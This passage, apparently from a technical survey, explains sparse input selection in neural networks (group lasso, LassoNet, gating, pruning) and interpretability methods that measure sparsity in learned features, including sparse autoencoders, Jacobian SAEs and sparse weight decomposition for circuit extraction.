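Predicting well is easier than choosing the right inputs. The group lasso shrinks long columns by as much as short ones, so a penalty strong enough to remove the irrelevant inputs also shrinks the weights of the relevant ones and worsens the fit. Researchers usually choose the $\lambda$ with the lowest error on held-out data, which leads them to a weaker penalty that leaves the irrelevant inputs in.

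Dinh and Ho generated data from networks with 50 inputs, of which 10 were relevant, and fitted 5,000 examples in each of 100 runs. The group lasso never selected the correct set of inputs. It kept all 10 relevant inputs in 99 runs but failed to discard the others.

Their remedy, the adaptive group lasso, trains twice. The first fit, with the ordinary group lasso, gives an estimate $\hat{w}_j$ of each column. The second fit uses the penalty

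$$\zeta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert w_j \rVert_2}{\lVert \hat{w}_j \rVert_2^{\gamma}},$$

where $\zeta$ sets the overall strength. With $\gamma = 2$, the value in their simulations, an input whose first estimate had length 0.1 pays 100 times as much per unit of length as one whose estimate had length 1. This found the correct set in 63 of the 100 runs. Its mistakes went the other way, since it sometimes removed inputs that mattered.

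Concave penalties get a similar effect from a single penalty. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, use two of them, the minimax concave penalty (MCP) and the smoothly clipped absolute deviation (SCAD). For a column of length $t$, MCP is

$$\rho(t) = \begin{cases} \lambda t - \dfrac{t^2}{2a} & \text{if } t \le a\lambda, \\[4pt] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } t > a\lambda. \end{cases}$$

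The penalty rises with slope $\lambda$ near zero, like the group lasso. The slope then falls steadily to zero at $t = a\lambda$, so the penalty does not shrink columns longer than this. SCAD's slope stays at $\lambda$ a little longer before it falls.

In the simulations, the outcome depended on four inputs through the function $\log(|x_1| + 0.1) + x_1x_2 + x_2 + e^{x_3 + x_4}$, plus noise. With 500 examples and 20 inputs, the group lasso kept 19.3 inputs on average and MCP kept 4.2. With 1,000 inputs, the group lasso kept 245 and still missed 29% of the relevant ones, while MCP kept 4.1 and missed 6%. Classification was harder because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information, and with 1,000 inputs MCP kept 6.5 and missed 16% of the relevant ones.

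The main theoretical result is that the adaptive group lasso is selection-consistent, meaning that the probability of choosing exactly the right inputs approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, first proved this for networks with one hidden layer and a particular smooth activation function, assuming that the network behind the data has no redundant hidden units. Their later theorem covers deep networks and drops the last requirement, but it still assumes that

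- the data come from a network of the chosen architecture, plus random noise;
- the activation functions are analytic (very smooth), which excludes ReLU;
- the network and its number of inputs stay fixed as the data grow;
- no input is an exact function of the others.

It also describes the weights with the lowest possible penalised loss, which training may not reach. The first assumption is the hardest to accept for real data, because nobody knows whether a disease follows a three-layer network. For concave penalties, Luo and Halabi cite earlier theory from penalised regression and rely on simulations to argue that these penalties work in networks.

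There are theorems for ReLU networks, but they cover small ones. *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization* (2023) shows that a Lasso-type method can recover a two-layer network that depends on few of its inputs, even when there are far fewer examples than inputs, but the result does not cover wide networks. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a different selection method is consistent under conditions that two-layer ReLU networks can satisfy, including a technical restriction on the first-layer weights.

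### LassoNet

The LassoNet of Lemhadri and colleagues gives each input a single number that decides whether the network may use it. It adds a skip connection, a direct linear link from the inputs to the output, to an ordinary network $g_W$:

$$f(x) = \theta^\top x + g_W(x).$$

Training then minimises the loss $L$ plus an L1 penalty on the skip weights alone, under a constraint:

$$\min_{\theta, W}\; L(\theta, W) + \lambda \sum_{j} |\theta_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |W_{kj}| \le M|\theta_j| \;\text{ for every hidden unit } k.$$

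If $\theta_j = 0$, the constraint forces every first-layer weight leaving input $j$ to zero, so the model no longer depends on that input. The L1 penalty can remove inputs here because each input has only one skip weight, as in the ordinary Lasso.

The number $M$ sets how much nonlinearity a given skip weight allows. At $M = 0$, only the linear part remains and LassoNet becomes the Lasso. At the default, $M = 10$, a first-layer weight of 1 requires a skip weight of at least 0.1. An input that uses the hidden layer therefore adds at least $\lambda/M$ times its largest first-layer weight to the penalty. This means LassoNet includes a group penalty based on the largest weight in the column instead of the column's length. An input with no linear effect can remain selected, since $g_W$ can cancel the linear term.

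Each training step has two parts. The first is an ordinary gradient step on all the weights, which ignores the penalty and the constraint. Suppose that it leaves input $j$ with skip weight $v$ and first-layer weights $u$. The second part, the proximal step, replaces them with the nearest values $b$ and $w$ that satisfy the constraint, allowing for the penalty:

$$\min_{b,\, w}\; \tfrac{1}{2}(v - b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - w \rVert_2^2 + \tau|b| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |w_k| \le M|b|,$$

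where $\tau$ is $\lambda$ times the step size. Although the problem is not convex, Lemhadri and colleagues solve it exactly by sorting the entries of $u$. Working through it also gives a simple rule for removal: the input goes exactly when $|v| + M\sum_k |u_k| \le \tau$.

For example, let $M = 1$, $\tau = 0.3$, $v = 0.1$ and $u = (0.8, 0.1)$. The Lasso would remove this input because $v$ is below $\tau$, but LassoNet keeps it because the sum is 1.0, which is above $\tau$. The solution is $b = 0.3$ and $w = (0.3, 0.1)$, so the skip weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the larger hidden weight falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If $u$ were $(0.1, 0.05)$, the sum would be 0.25 and all three weights would become zero in the same step.

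Training starts with the full network and no penalty. The algorithm then raises $\lambda$ by a small factor, trains briefly from the current weights, counts the remaining inputs, and repeats until none remain. The path from dense to sparse takes about as much computation as training one model. The Lasso usually runs in the other direction, from few inputs to many, but Lemhadri and colleagues found that this left LassoNet in poor local minima. Luo and Halabi saw the same problem with their penalties. When they started from a sparse network, the model stayed sparse until $\lambda$ was very small and then jumped to using every input.

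One test used protein levels from mouse brains, with 1,080 samples, 77 proteins and eight classes of mouse. Lemhadri and colleagues report that about 35 proteins were enough for maximal accuracy. This looks optimistic given their comparison of methods, in which a new network trained on 50 proteins chosen by LassoNet reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for all 77. The figure of 35 is therefore probably the point where one accuracy curve levels off. The accuracy lost by using only 50 inputs varies between datasets. Accuracy at recognising activities was 84.9% with 50 of 561 smartphone measurements, against 85.3% with all of them. On speech data, accuracy was 88.5% with 50 of 617 measurements, against 95.3% with all of them.

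### Gates on the inputs

Another family of methods multiplies each input by a gate that training can close. With stochastic gates, as *GRAFT* (2026) uses them to predict patients' survival times, the gate for input $j$ during training is

$$z_j = \max(0, \min(1, \eta_j + \varepsilon_j)),$$

where $\eta_j$ is a learned number and $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise. The noise makes the probability that a gate is open a smooth function of $\eta_j$, so gradient descent can reduce the expected number of open gates. After training, the noise is dropped and an input with $\eta_j \le 0$ has no effect. In the simulation with 1,000 inputs, Luo and Halabi found that an earlier version of stochastic gates kept 19 inputs on average, far fewer than the group lasso but more than the four that mattered.

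*Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) needs no noise. It writes the column of weights leaving an input as a list of numbers multiplied by $D - 1$ gates, with an ordinary squared penalty on every factor. The total penalty for a column of length $t$ is then at least $D\,t^{2/D}$, which is reached when all $D$ factors are equally large. For $D = 2$ this minimum is $2t$, the group lasso penalty. For $D = 3$ or 4 it is concave in $t$, so it shrinks short columns strongly and long ones weakly. In a comparison on the six datasets from the LassoNet paper, $D = 3$ and $D = 4$ beat LassoNet at almost every number of inputs, while $D = 2$ often did worse than LassoNet. This would be expected if the problem with the group lasso is that it shrinks columns of all lengths equally.

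### Tracing pruned weights back to inputs

Structured pruning can also select inputs if it removes all the weights from an input as a group. Hubens, Delvigne and colleagues (2023), in *Induced Feature Selection by Structured Pruning*, prune whole columns of each weight matrix, choosing those with the smallest total magnitude. Each column of the first matrix corresponds to one pixel, and if that column is pruned, they delete the pixel from every image before training again.

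On small greyscale photographs in ten categories, with three quarters of the columns removed, the pruned network reached 38.1% accuracy. A dense network trained on the remaining pixels reached 42.6%, and a network retrained without the removed pixels or the pruned weights reached 40.7%. All three used the same quarter of the pixels, so the dense network's advantage came from its later layers and its training.

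In experiments by Hubens and colleagues, the dense network on fewer pixels did best in seven of nine comparisons. They conclude that removing both pixels and weights works better than pruning weights alone, but this result was less consistent. For the fully connected network on photographs in 100 categories, removing both was worse at all three levels of sparsity.

A convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole image, so an empty group in the first layer removes a colour channel instead of a pixel. A dense network trained on one channel of the ten-category photographs scored 92.5%, compared with 94.1% for all three. Using one channel reduces the input by two thirds, but the output still depends on every location in the image.

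*EntryPrune* uses a sparse input layer followed by a dense network. To choose $K$ inputs, it keeps the current best $K$ connected along with a random set of candidates. After a fixed number of training batches, it adds up the gradients on each input's first-layer weights, takes the total magnitude, and standardises the result across the connected inputs. A candidate keeps the score from its first period in the network. The $K$ inputs with the highest scores stay, and new random candidates with weights close to zero replace the rest.

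Scoring each input on its first period makes the comparison fair, since weights that have trained longer tend to be larger. Drawing candidates at random also helps find inputs that matter only in combination, like the two switches whose answer is "yes" when exactly one is on. A method that admits inputs by their initial gradient could miss both. The switches are useful only when both are in the network, so drawing more candidates helps, but it also disturbs the rest of the network more at each exchange.

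The method beat competitors including LassoNet on 9 of 13 datasets. On handwritten digits, a variant averaged 96.3% accuracy over several values of $K$, compared with 94.3% for the best earlier method. These scores come from a separate classifier trained on the chosen inputs. There is no proof that the algorithm converges, because each exchange changes the problem that training solves.

### Few inputs and many weights

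*EntryPrune* leaves the layers after the inputs dense. The table compares this approach with random pruning on the running example, using the layer-by-layer estimate given earlier.

| Network | Weights left | Weight sparsity | Model inputs the output can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2,001,000 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 990 inputs dropped | 1,011,000 | 49.5% | at most 10 |
| 98% of weights removed at random | about 40,000 | 98% | about 999 |
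| 990 inputs dropped, then 98% of the remaining weights removed | about 20,000 | 99% | at most 10 |

Selecting inputs cannot make this network half sparse, because removing all but one input still leaves 1,002,000 weights, more than half the total. The more layers a network has after the first, the less its weight sparsity reflects how many inputs it uses. The network in the last row has both kinds of sparsity, but getting both takes two separate operations.

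### One list for the model, for each output or for each example

All the methods so far produce one list of inputs for the whole model. When LassoNet has several outputs, each input gets a skip weight for every output, and a group penalty keeps or removes those weights together. The hidden layers are dense, so an input kept because it matters for one output stays available to all of them.

A shared list of inputs can be much longer than any single output needs. If each of ten digit scores could be computed from 30 pixels and the ten sets didn't overlap, the model would need 300 pixels, and in a dense network each score would generally depend on all of them. Training a separate network for each score could give each one its own short list, but would lose the benefit of shared hidden units. Even then, each digit's probability would depend on all 300 pixels, because softmax computes it from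 all ten scores. Limiting how many learned features each output uses in the last layer also gives separate lists, but of features rather than model inputs.

Other methods choose a new list of inputs for each example. One part of the model selects a few inputs and another predicts from those alone, as in *From Pixels to Perception* (2025). This suits photographs, where the relevant object can be anywhere. But if the selecting part sees the whole image, changing a pixel outside the list can change the list, and with it the prediction. The output then depends functionally on every pixel, just as the maximum of $n$ numbers depends on all of them. Some selectors avoid using the whole image by choosing inputs step by step, based only on those already chosen. Others dim the unselected pixels without blacking them out, and *From Pixels to Perception* points out that those pixels may then still contribute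 to the prediction.

### Choosing among correlated inputs

A short list can also be partly arbitrary. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical in the data and the network needs their common value with first-layer weights $c$. It can put all the weight on one input or split it, giving $x_1$ the weights $\alpha c$ and $x_2$ the weights $(1 - \alpha)c$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The output on the data is the same, and so is the group lasso penalty:

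$$\lVert \alpha c \rVert_2 + \lVert (1-\alpha)c \rVert_2 = \lVert c \rVert_2.$$

LassoNet's penalty doesn't depend on $\alpha$, for the same reason. A squared penalty is smallest at $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which keeps both inputs. A concave penalty favours keeping only one, and the random starting weights determine which. Luo and Halabi apply both kinds of penalty to the first layer, so one term favours keeping both inputs while the other favours keeping one.

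Exact copies are rare, but near-copies cause much the same problem when data are limited. Dinh and Ho's condition on correlations is less restrictive than the usual ones for the Lasso, but their theorem applies as the number of examples grows without limit. With only a few hundred patients, which of two closely correlated proteins the method selects can easily depend on noise.

One way to check a selection is to repeat it on different parts of the data. Luo and Halabi did this with 635 clinical and genetic variables from 631 men in a prostate cancer trial. They split the patients at random 100 times and recorded how often SCAD chose each variable. An input chosen in nearly every split is more reliable than one chosen in a tenth of them. However, if two inputs are nearly identical, SCAD may choose one in some splits and the other in others, so each may look unreliable even when the information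 they share is essential. LassoNet selects inputs only by how well they predict, so *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) adds a related requirement to training, favouring inputs that remain useful under small worst-case changes to the data.

Whether the arbitrariness matters depends on how the list is used. A clinic that wants a cheaper test can measure either of two interchangeable proteins, but a biologist would be wrong to conclude that the protein left off the list has nothing to do with the disease. Lemhadri and colleagues note that LassoNet gives no measure of statistical significance, and they advise confirming the selected inputs by other means.

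## Sparse in which units: raw inputs, neurons or learned features

Pixels and protein levels are measured, so the data determine what counts as one input. Inside a network, we can choose the units, because different lists of numbers can hold the same information as a layer's activations. For example, we can replace two activations with their sum and difference. Such a change can alter both the number of zero weights and the number of features each output depends on, even though the network still computes the same function.

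### Rotating the inputs of a two-by-two layer

Take a linear layer with two inputs and two outputs, $y_1 = 2x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$. Its weight matrix is diagonal:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Half the weights are zero, and each output depends on one input. Now rotate the input axes by 45 degrees, which gives the coordinates

$$u_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

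Solving for the old inputs gives $x_1 = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $x_2 = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt2$. In the new coordinates, the same layer has the weight matrix

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt2 & -\sqrt2 \\ 1/\sqrt2 & 1/\sqrt2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No weight is zero any more, so each output depends on both inputs, but the function hasn't changed. For $x = (3, 1)$, the new coordinates are about $(2.83, -1.41)$, and both matrices give $y = (6, 1)$.

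A change of units can also make any matrix sparse. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and $\Sigma$ is zero off its diagonal. If we measure the inputs along the columns of $V$ and the outputs along the columns of $U$, every output depends on at most one input. So every linear layer is feature-sparse in some units, and a claim that each output depends on one feature means little unless there is an independent reason for choosing those units.

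ReLU gives us a reason to measure sparsity in neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately. Applied to $(1, -1)$, it gives $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ to $(0, -\sqrt2)$, ReLU gives $(0, 0)$, which stays $(0, 0)$ when we rotate back. Rotating the values that enter a ReLU therefore changes the network. But no ReLU acts on a transformer's residual stream, the running list of activations to which each layer adds its output. We can rotate the stream without changing the model's outputs if we adjust every matrix connected to it and make small changes to the steps that rescale activations. The rotation changes which weights are close to zero, so magnitude pruning would remove different ones.

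A rotation inside the network doesn't change which words or pixels the output depends on, but re-encoding the data can change how many inputs it depends on. For example, the average brightness of a 1,024-pixel image depends on every pixel, but on only one coefficient of the image's Walsh–Hadamard transform.

### Superposition

A network can also represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small models built for the purpose.

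Three features in two neurons are enough to show how it works. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_2 = (-1, 0), \qquad d_3 = \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If the features have values $f_1, f_2, f_3 \ge 0$, the two neurons (before any ReLU) hold

$$h_1 = \tfrac12 f_1 - f_2 + \tfrac12 f_3, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(f_1 - f_3).$$

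A later unit can recover the first feature by weighting the neurons with $d_1$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}h_2\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3\right).$$

When only one feature is active, the unit correctly outputs $f_1$ if it is the first feature and zero otherwise. When the first two features both equal 1, the unit outputs $\tfrac12$ instead of 1, and when all three are equal, both neurons are zero and the information is lost. The arrangement works well if features are rarely active together. If each is active on 1% of examples, independently, two or more are active together on about three examples in 10,000.

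Now compare a unit with only one incoming weight, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$. It outputs $\tfrac12$ when only the first feature is active at 1, and also when only the third is. This unit has a lower fan-in than the previous one, but it responds to two features where the other responds to one. (Both units depend functionally on all three features, because the features interfere when they are active together.)

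The mixing is far greater in wide layers. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, so 1,000 neurons could represent 10,000 features with little interference between any two. Each neuron would then carry a small part of all 10,000. A unit with a fan-in of 20, as in the 98% sparse example network, would receive input from every feature through those 20 neurons.

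Later layers can also compute with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues built a small model that computes absolute values while its features remain in superposition. The features a network represents depend partly on the data and partly on training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes toy models trained on data with 1,000 features. Most features were represented by vectors with length close to 1 or close to 0, and frequent features tended to have longer vectors. Changing the weight decay changed the degree of superposition.

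### Zero weights, inactive features and unused features

People use "sparse" for three properties of a layer:

- few of its weights are nonzero (weight sparsity);
- few of its features are active on any one example (activation sparsity);
- few input features lie behind each output feature (feature sparsity, with the layer's features as inputs).

If the features are the neurons on either side of a single linear layer, the first and third properties are the same, as in the opening example. They differ when the features are learned directions, because the weights connect neurons, not features. Activation sparsity is separate from both. The Walsh–Hadamard network is 99.8% weight-sparse, but nearly all of its intermediate values are nonzero on a typical input.

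Mixture-of-experts models are sparse only in the second sense. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token and runs the few with the highest scores. If the router chooses four of 64 equally sized experts, 94% of the expert weights go unused for that token. But those weights aren't zero, and the layer may use them for the next token, so its weight sparsity is about 0%.

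The router also does not reduce the number of features that an output depends on. The router and each chosen expert normally take the whole list of activations as input, so a change in any activation can alter the chosen experts' results or cause the router to choose other experts.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds its features in superposition, neurons are poor units for describing it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better ones. In the standard form, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses, an encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $s$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

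$$s = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature in the dictionary, and the corresponding entry of $s$ is the amount of that feature. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ while keeping most entries of $s$ at zero, either with an L1 penalty on $s$ or with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest.

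For the three features in two neurons, the ideal dictionary has three entries, whose decoder columns are $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. An encoder whose rows are the same directions recovers the features exactly whenever only one is active.

SAEs are therefore trained for activation sparsity. Their own weights are usually dense, so each learned feature depends on nearly every neuron in the layer. The training loss also has no term for the computation between two layers, so an output feature can depend on every active input feature.

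*SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes how training each layer's dictionary separately can even add connections. A feature in one layer's dictionary may be missing from the next, or the next dictionary may split it into several finer features or merge it with a correlated one. If one dictionary has an entry for animals and the next has separate entries for dogs, cats and horses, the animal feature appears to connect to all three, even if the model only copied its activations from one layer to the next.

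### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

The Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues have both the second and third properties. They apply to a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), the two-matrix network that processes each position's activations separately. The MLP maps an input $x$ to an output $y = f(x)$. One SAE learns a dictionary for $x$ and another for $y$, both with the TopK rule.

To express the MLP in terms of learned features, they define a function from the input features $s_x$ to the output features $s_y$:

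$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k.$$

Working from right to left, $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest input features, the decoder $d_x$ turns them into ordinary activations, the MLP processes these, and the encoder $e_y$ converts the result into output features. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|.$$

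The first two terms are mean squared reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty on the Jacobian of $f_s$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives two ordinary SAEs. Training changes only the dictionaries, not the language model's weights, so the method searches for units in which the existing computation looks sparse.

A direct calculation of the penalty would be far too large. With about 32,000 features on each side, one token's Jacobian has about a billion entries, and a batch of 1,000 tokens has a trillion. But only $k$ features are active on each side, and the TopK rules make the derivative zero for all the others. That leaves $k \times k$ entries, or 1,024 for $k = 32$, which was the usual setting. For these, the chain rule gives

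$$J_{\text{active}} = \big(W^{\text{enc}}_{y}\,W_2\big)\;D\;\big(W_1\,W^{\text{dec}}_{x}\big),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weight matrices, $W^{\text{dec}}_x$ and $W^{\text{enc}}_y$ contain only the columns and rows of active features, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each hidden neuron's activation function. With this formula, training a pair on Pythia-70m, a small language model, took 72 minutes. A single ordinary SAE took 33, so the Jacobian penalty adds little to the cost of training two.

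The formula also shows how feature sparsity can exist without weight sparsity. Each entry of $J_{\text{active}}$ is a sum over all the MLP's hidden neurons, and pruning has removed none of their weights. An entry can still be small if its terms are small or cancel.

### What the Jacobian penalty achieves

On Pythia-410m, Farnik and colleagues found far fewer derivatives above their thresholds with the penalty than with ordinary SAEs. This count would also fall if every derivative shrank by the same factor, so they compared norms of the Jacobian, some of which depend mainly on the many small entries and others on the few large ones. Uniform shrinkage would reduce all of these norms at about the same rate. On a layer of Pythia-70m, the Jacobian became slightly smaller overall, but most of the change came from greater sparsity.

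The derivatives vary widely in size. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the median pair of features had an average absolute derivative of about 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reached 0.40. Both features in that strong pair were active on the part of a negative contraction before "'t", such as "didn" or "couldn".

How much worse the reconstruction gets depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ on Pythia-410m, predictions from the reconstructed activations were only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs, and automated scores of how well a language model can describe each feature were about the same. In smaller models, quality fell clearly when $\lambda$ was above 1. Almost all of the damage was in the second SAE, and Farnik and colleagues do not settle why.

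They also tried the method on copies of the models with random weights. The trained models had sparser Jacobians than the random ones, with or without the penalty, and the penalty made a larger relative difference in the trained models. This suggests that the method finds structure the language model learned. The control is useful because earlier work had found that ordinary SAEs get roughly equal automated interpretability scores on trained and random models. But the comparison counts derivatives above 0.01, so it is open to the objection about uniform shrinkage, since a trained MLP with smaller derivatives overall would also have fewer above that threshold.

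### How far the derivatives can be trusted

In the large-step test described earlier, the derivatives usually predicted the change. Farnik and colleagues also classified the curves relating one input feature to one output feature, with all other input features fixed. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to some point and then jumped onto a straight line, and 2% had another shape.

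The jumps explain most of the wrong predictions in the large-step test. If an output feature is active but close to its jump, lowering the input feature can switch the output feature off. In these cases, the derivative was close to zero but the true change was large. This type of error matters most for counting dependencies because it makes a connection look absent.

A straight line also doesn't show that the slope is the same across examples, because each curve varies only one feature at a time. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ is a straight line in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$, but its slope is $x_2$, which changes between examples. In Pythia-410m, the derivative for a typical pair of features had a standard deviation of about 0.0003 across tokens, compared with an average size of 0.0007. The slopes therefore vary moderately, so a Jacobian measured on one token only roughly approximates the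 Jacobian on another.

The set of active features also changes from token to token. An output feature has at most 32 active inputs on each token, but it can depend on many more over a whole text. Because $f_s$ starts from the reconstruction $\hat x$, the Jacobian also misses any dependence on the part of $x$ that the dictionary fails to capture.

The method also covers only one MLP at a time. It excludes attention, so an output feature with three strong input features may still depend, through them, on every word in the text. The first version assumes GPT-2's MLP design, while most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which one set of hidden values multiplies another. Farnik and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to gated MLPs fairly easily. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) calculates Jacobians between SAE features at one position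 across a whole transformer block, including attention. It holds the keys and values of all earlier positions fixed, so it leaves out the effect of changing an earlier word.

### An independent test

Fillingham and colleagues tested Jacobian SAEs by removing connections. They trained a transformer with only 216,000 parameters on Shakespeare, ranked the connections between two layers' features by estimated importance, and kept only the top $n$. For a range of $n$, they measured how far the model's predictions moved from the originals. Their score is the area under the resulting curve, and a smaller area means that fewer connections suffice.

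Summed over the model's four MLPs, Jacobian SAEs improved the score by 8.5% compared with ordinary TopK SAEs. The score was 24.5% better in the second layer and 9.6% better in the third, but 14% worse in the fourth. It was also worse in the first, at about seven times the score with ordinary SAEs, which Fillingham and colleagues attribute to poor tuning. Scores in that layer were so low that this hardly affected the total. This modest gain on a tiny model suggests that a sparser Jacobian need not lead to a much smaller set of sufficient connections, though it doesn't contradict the results on Pythia.

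They also propose an alternative, the staircase SAE, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the entries from earlier layers plus new ones. A feature that passes through a layer unchanged can therefore keep the same entry. They could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks, but staircase SAEs work there too. They report an improvement of about 60% over TopK SAEs, but only after dividing the score by the number of possible connections, which is larger for staircase SAEs. Without that division, staircase SAEs did better than TopK SAEs in the first layer and worse in the other three when tested across each MLP and its skip connection.

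### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Instead of learning a dictionary from activations, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite the weights of a trained model. They approximate a dense matrix by a product of two sparse ones, much as the butterfly factors rewrite the Walsh–Hadamard matrix:

$$W \approx AB.$$

In their notation, activations are a row vector $h$, so the layer computes $hW$. The product passes through a new set of intermediate units. Unit $i$ takes input through column $i$ of $A$ and sends output through row $i$ of $B$. The method looks for the factors that minimise

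$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \le K,$$

where the average is over activations from a sample of text and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts nonzero entries. No efficient algorithm is known that always finds the best solution, so the solver alternates. It holds $B$ fixed and fits $A$, zeroing all but the largest entries, then does the same for $B$. Finally, it freezes the pattern of zeros and refits the remaining values of one factor.

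A variant needs no text and makes $AB$ as close as possible to $W$. With $K$ at a quarter of the original number of weights, its relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the standard method. But the standard method damaged the language model's predictions less, for the same reason that Wanda takes input sizes into account.

The main experiment replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small, which connects 3,072 hidden neurons of an MLP to 768 outputs. The settings in the paper determine how many connections each of the 768 intermediate units has on average:

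| Factorisation | Nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$ | Inputs per unit | Outputs per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SVD | 2,949,120 | 3,072 | 768 |
| $K$ at half the original weights | 1,179,648 | 1,344 | 192 |
| $K$ at a quarter of the original weights | 589,824 | 576 | 192 |

To find a circuit for a task, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated contribution to the right answer, keep the top few, and replace the rest with their average activations. They then measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. They also do the reverse, removing the top units and measuring how much of the preference is lost. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights entering and leaving its units.

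The researchers compared the method mainly with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate part of a model using hidden features that are rarely active. To make the comparison fair, they matched the replacements on how well the whole model predicted text before any units were removed. With $K$ at half the original weights, the new method reached that level using 16,384 tokens, while the transcoders had trained on about two million. Its circuits then needed substantially fewer connections on all four tasks. The same held on several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, again with one matrix replaced. When the researchers replaced a whole MLP in GPT-2, the results were more mixed, and transcoders were competitive in several comparisons.

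For one task, choosing a year later than a given year, the paper reports 12,303 connections for the new method and 184,320 for a transcoder. These totals correspond to about 16 units with 768 connections each and 48 transcoder features with 3,840 each. The new method therefore used roughly a third as many units, each with about a fifth as many connections. However, this comparison used the new method's sparser setting, which raised the prediction loss by 0.0083, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder, so it was a less accurate replacement for the original matrix.

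The second factor follows largely from how the method builds its units. The same caution applies to a control in which Yan and colleagues used exact but dense factorisations, including the SVD. These needed more connections for the same behaviour, but each of their units has 3,840 connections by construction. The sparse factors usually needed fewer units too, although the dense versions were competitive on some tasks by that count.

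### Sparse factors and the inputs behind each output

Sparse factors barely restrict which inputs an output can use. With $K$ at a quarter of the original weights, each output takes input from 192 intermediate units on average, and each of those takes input from 576 of the 3,072 neurons. If the nonzero entries are placed at random, the probability that a given neuron has no path to a given output is $(1 - 0.1875)^{192}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-18}$. This is expected, since the factors are meant to reproduce a dense matrix in which every output depends on every neuron.

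Under the same assumption, even a small circuit of 16 units takes input from about 96% of the layer's 3,072 neurons. The advantage of the method is that a person can examine 16 intermediate quantities and switch each one off separately. However, each quantity is still a weighted sum of hundreds of neurons, and those neurons may mix many features.

The choice of units also remains partly arbitrary. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the factors can depend on the objective, the text sample, the starting values and the number of nonzero entries allowed. A run with different settings could therefore produce a different circuit for the same behaviour of the same model.

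## Do people understand a model better when its outputs use fewer features?

The last layer of most classifiers is linear and computes a score for each class. As in the single-layer example at the start, each score depends on exactly those features that have nonzero weights for that class. This makes the last layer a convenient place to test whether people understand a model better when each output uses fewer features.

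### A sparse last layer on frozen features

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), Wong, Santurkar and Mądry froze every layer of a trained network except the last and fitted a new, sparse last layer to the same features. Their main example is ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Its original last layer gives each category 2,048 weights, one for each feature.

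They chose fitting over pruning because statisticians have methods for sparse linear models that come with guarantees of optimality. The one they used, the elastic net, adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_j \left( \alpha\,|\beta_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\beta_j^2 \right),$$

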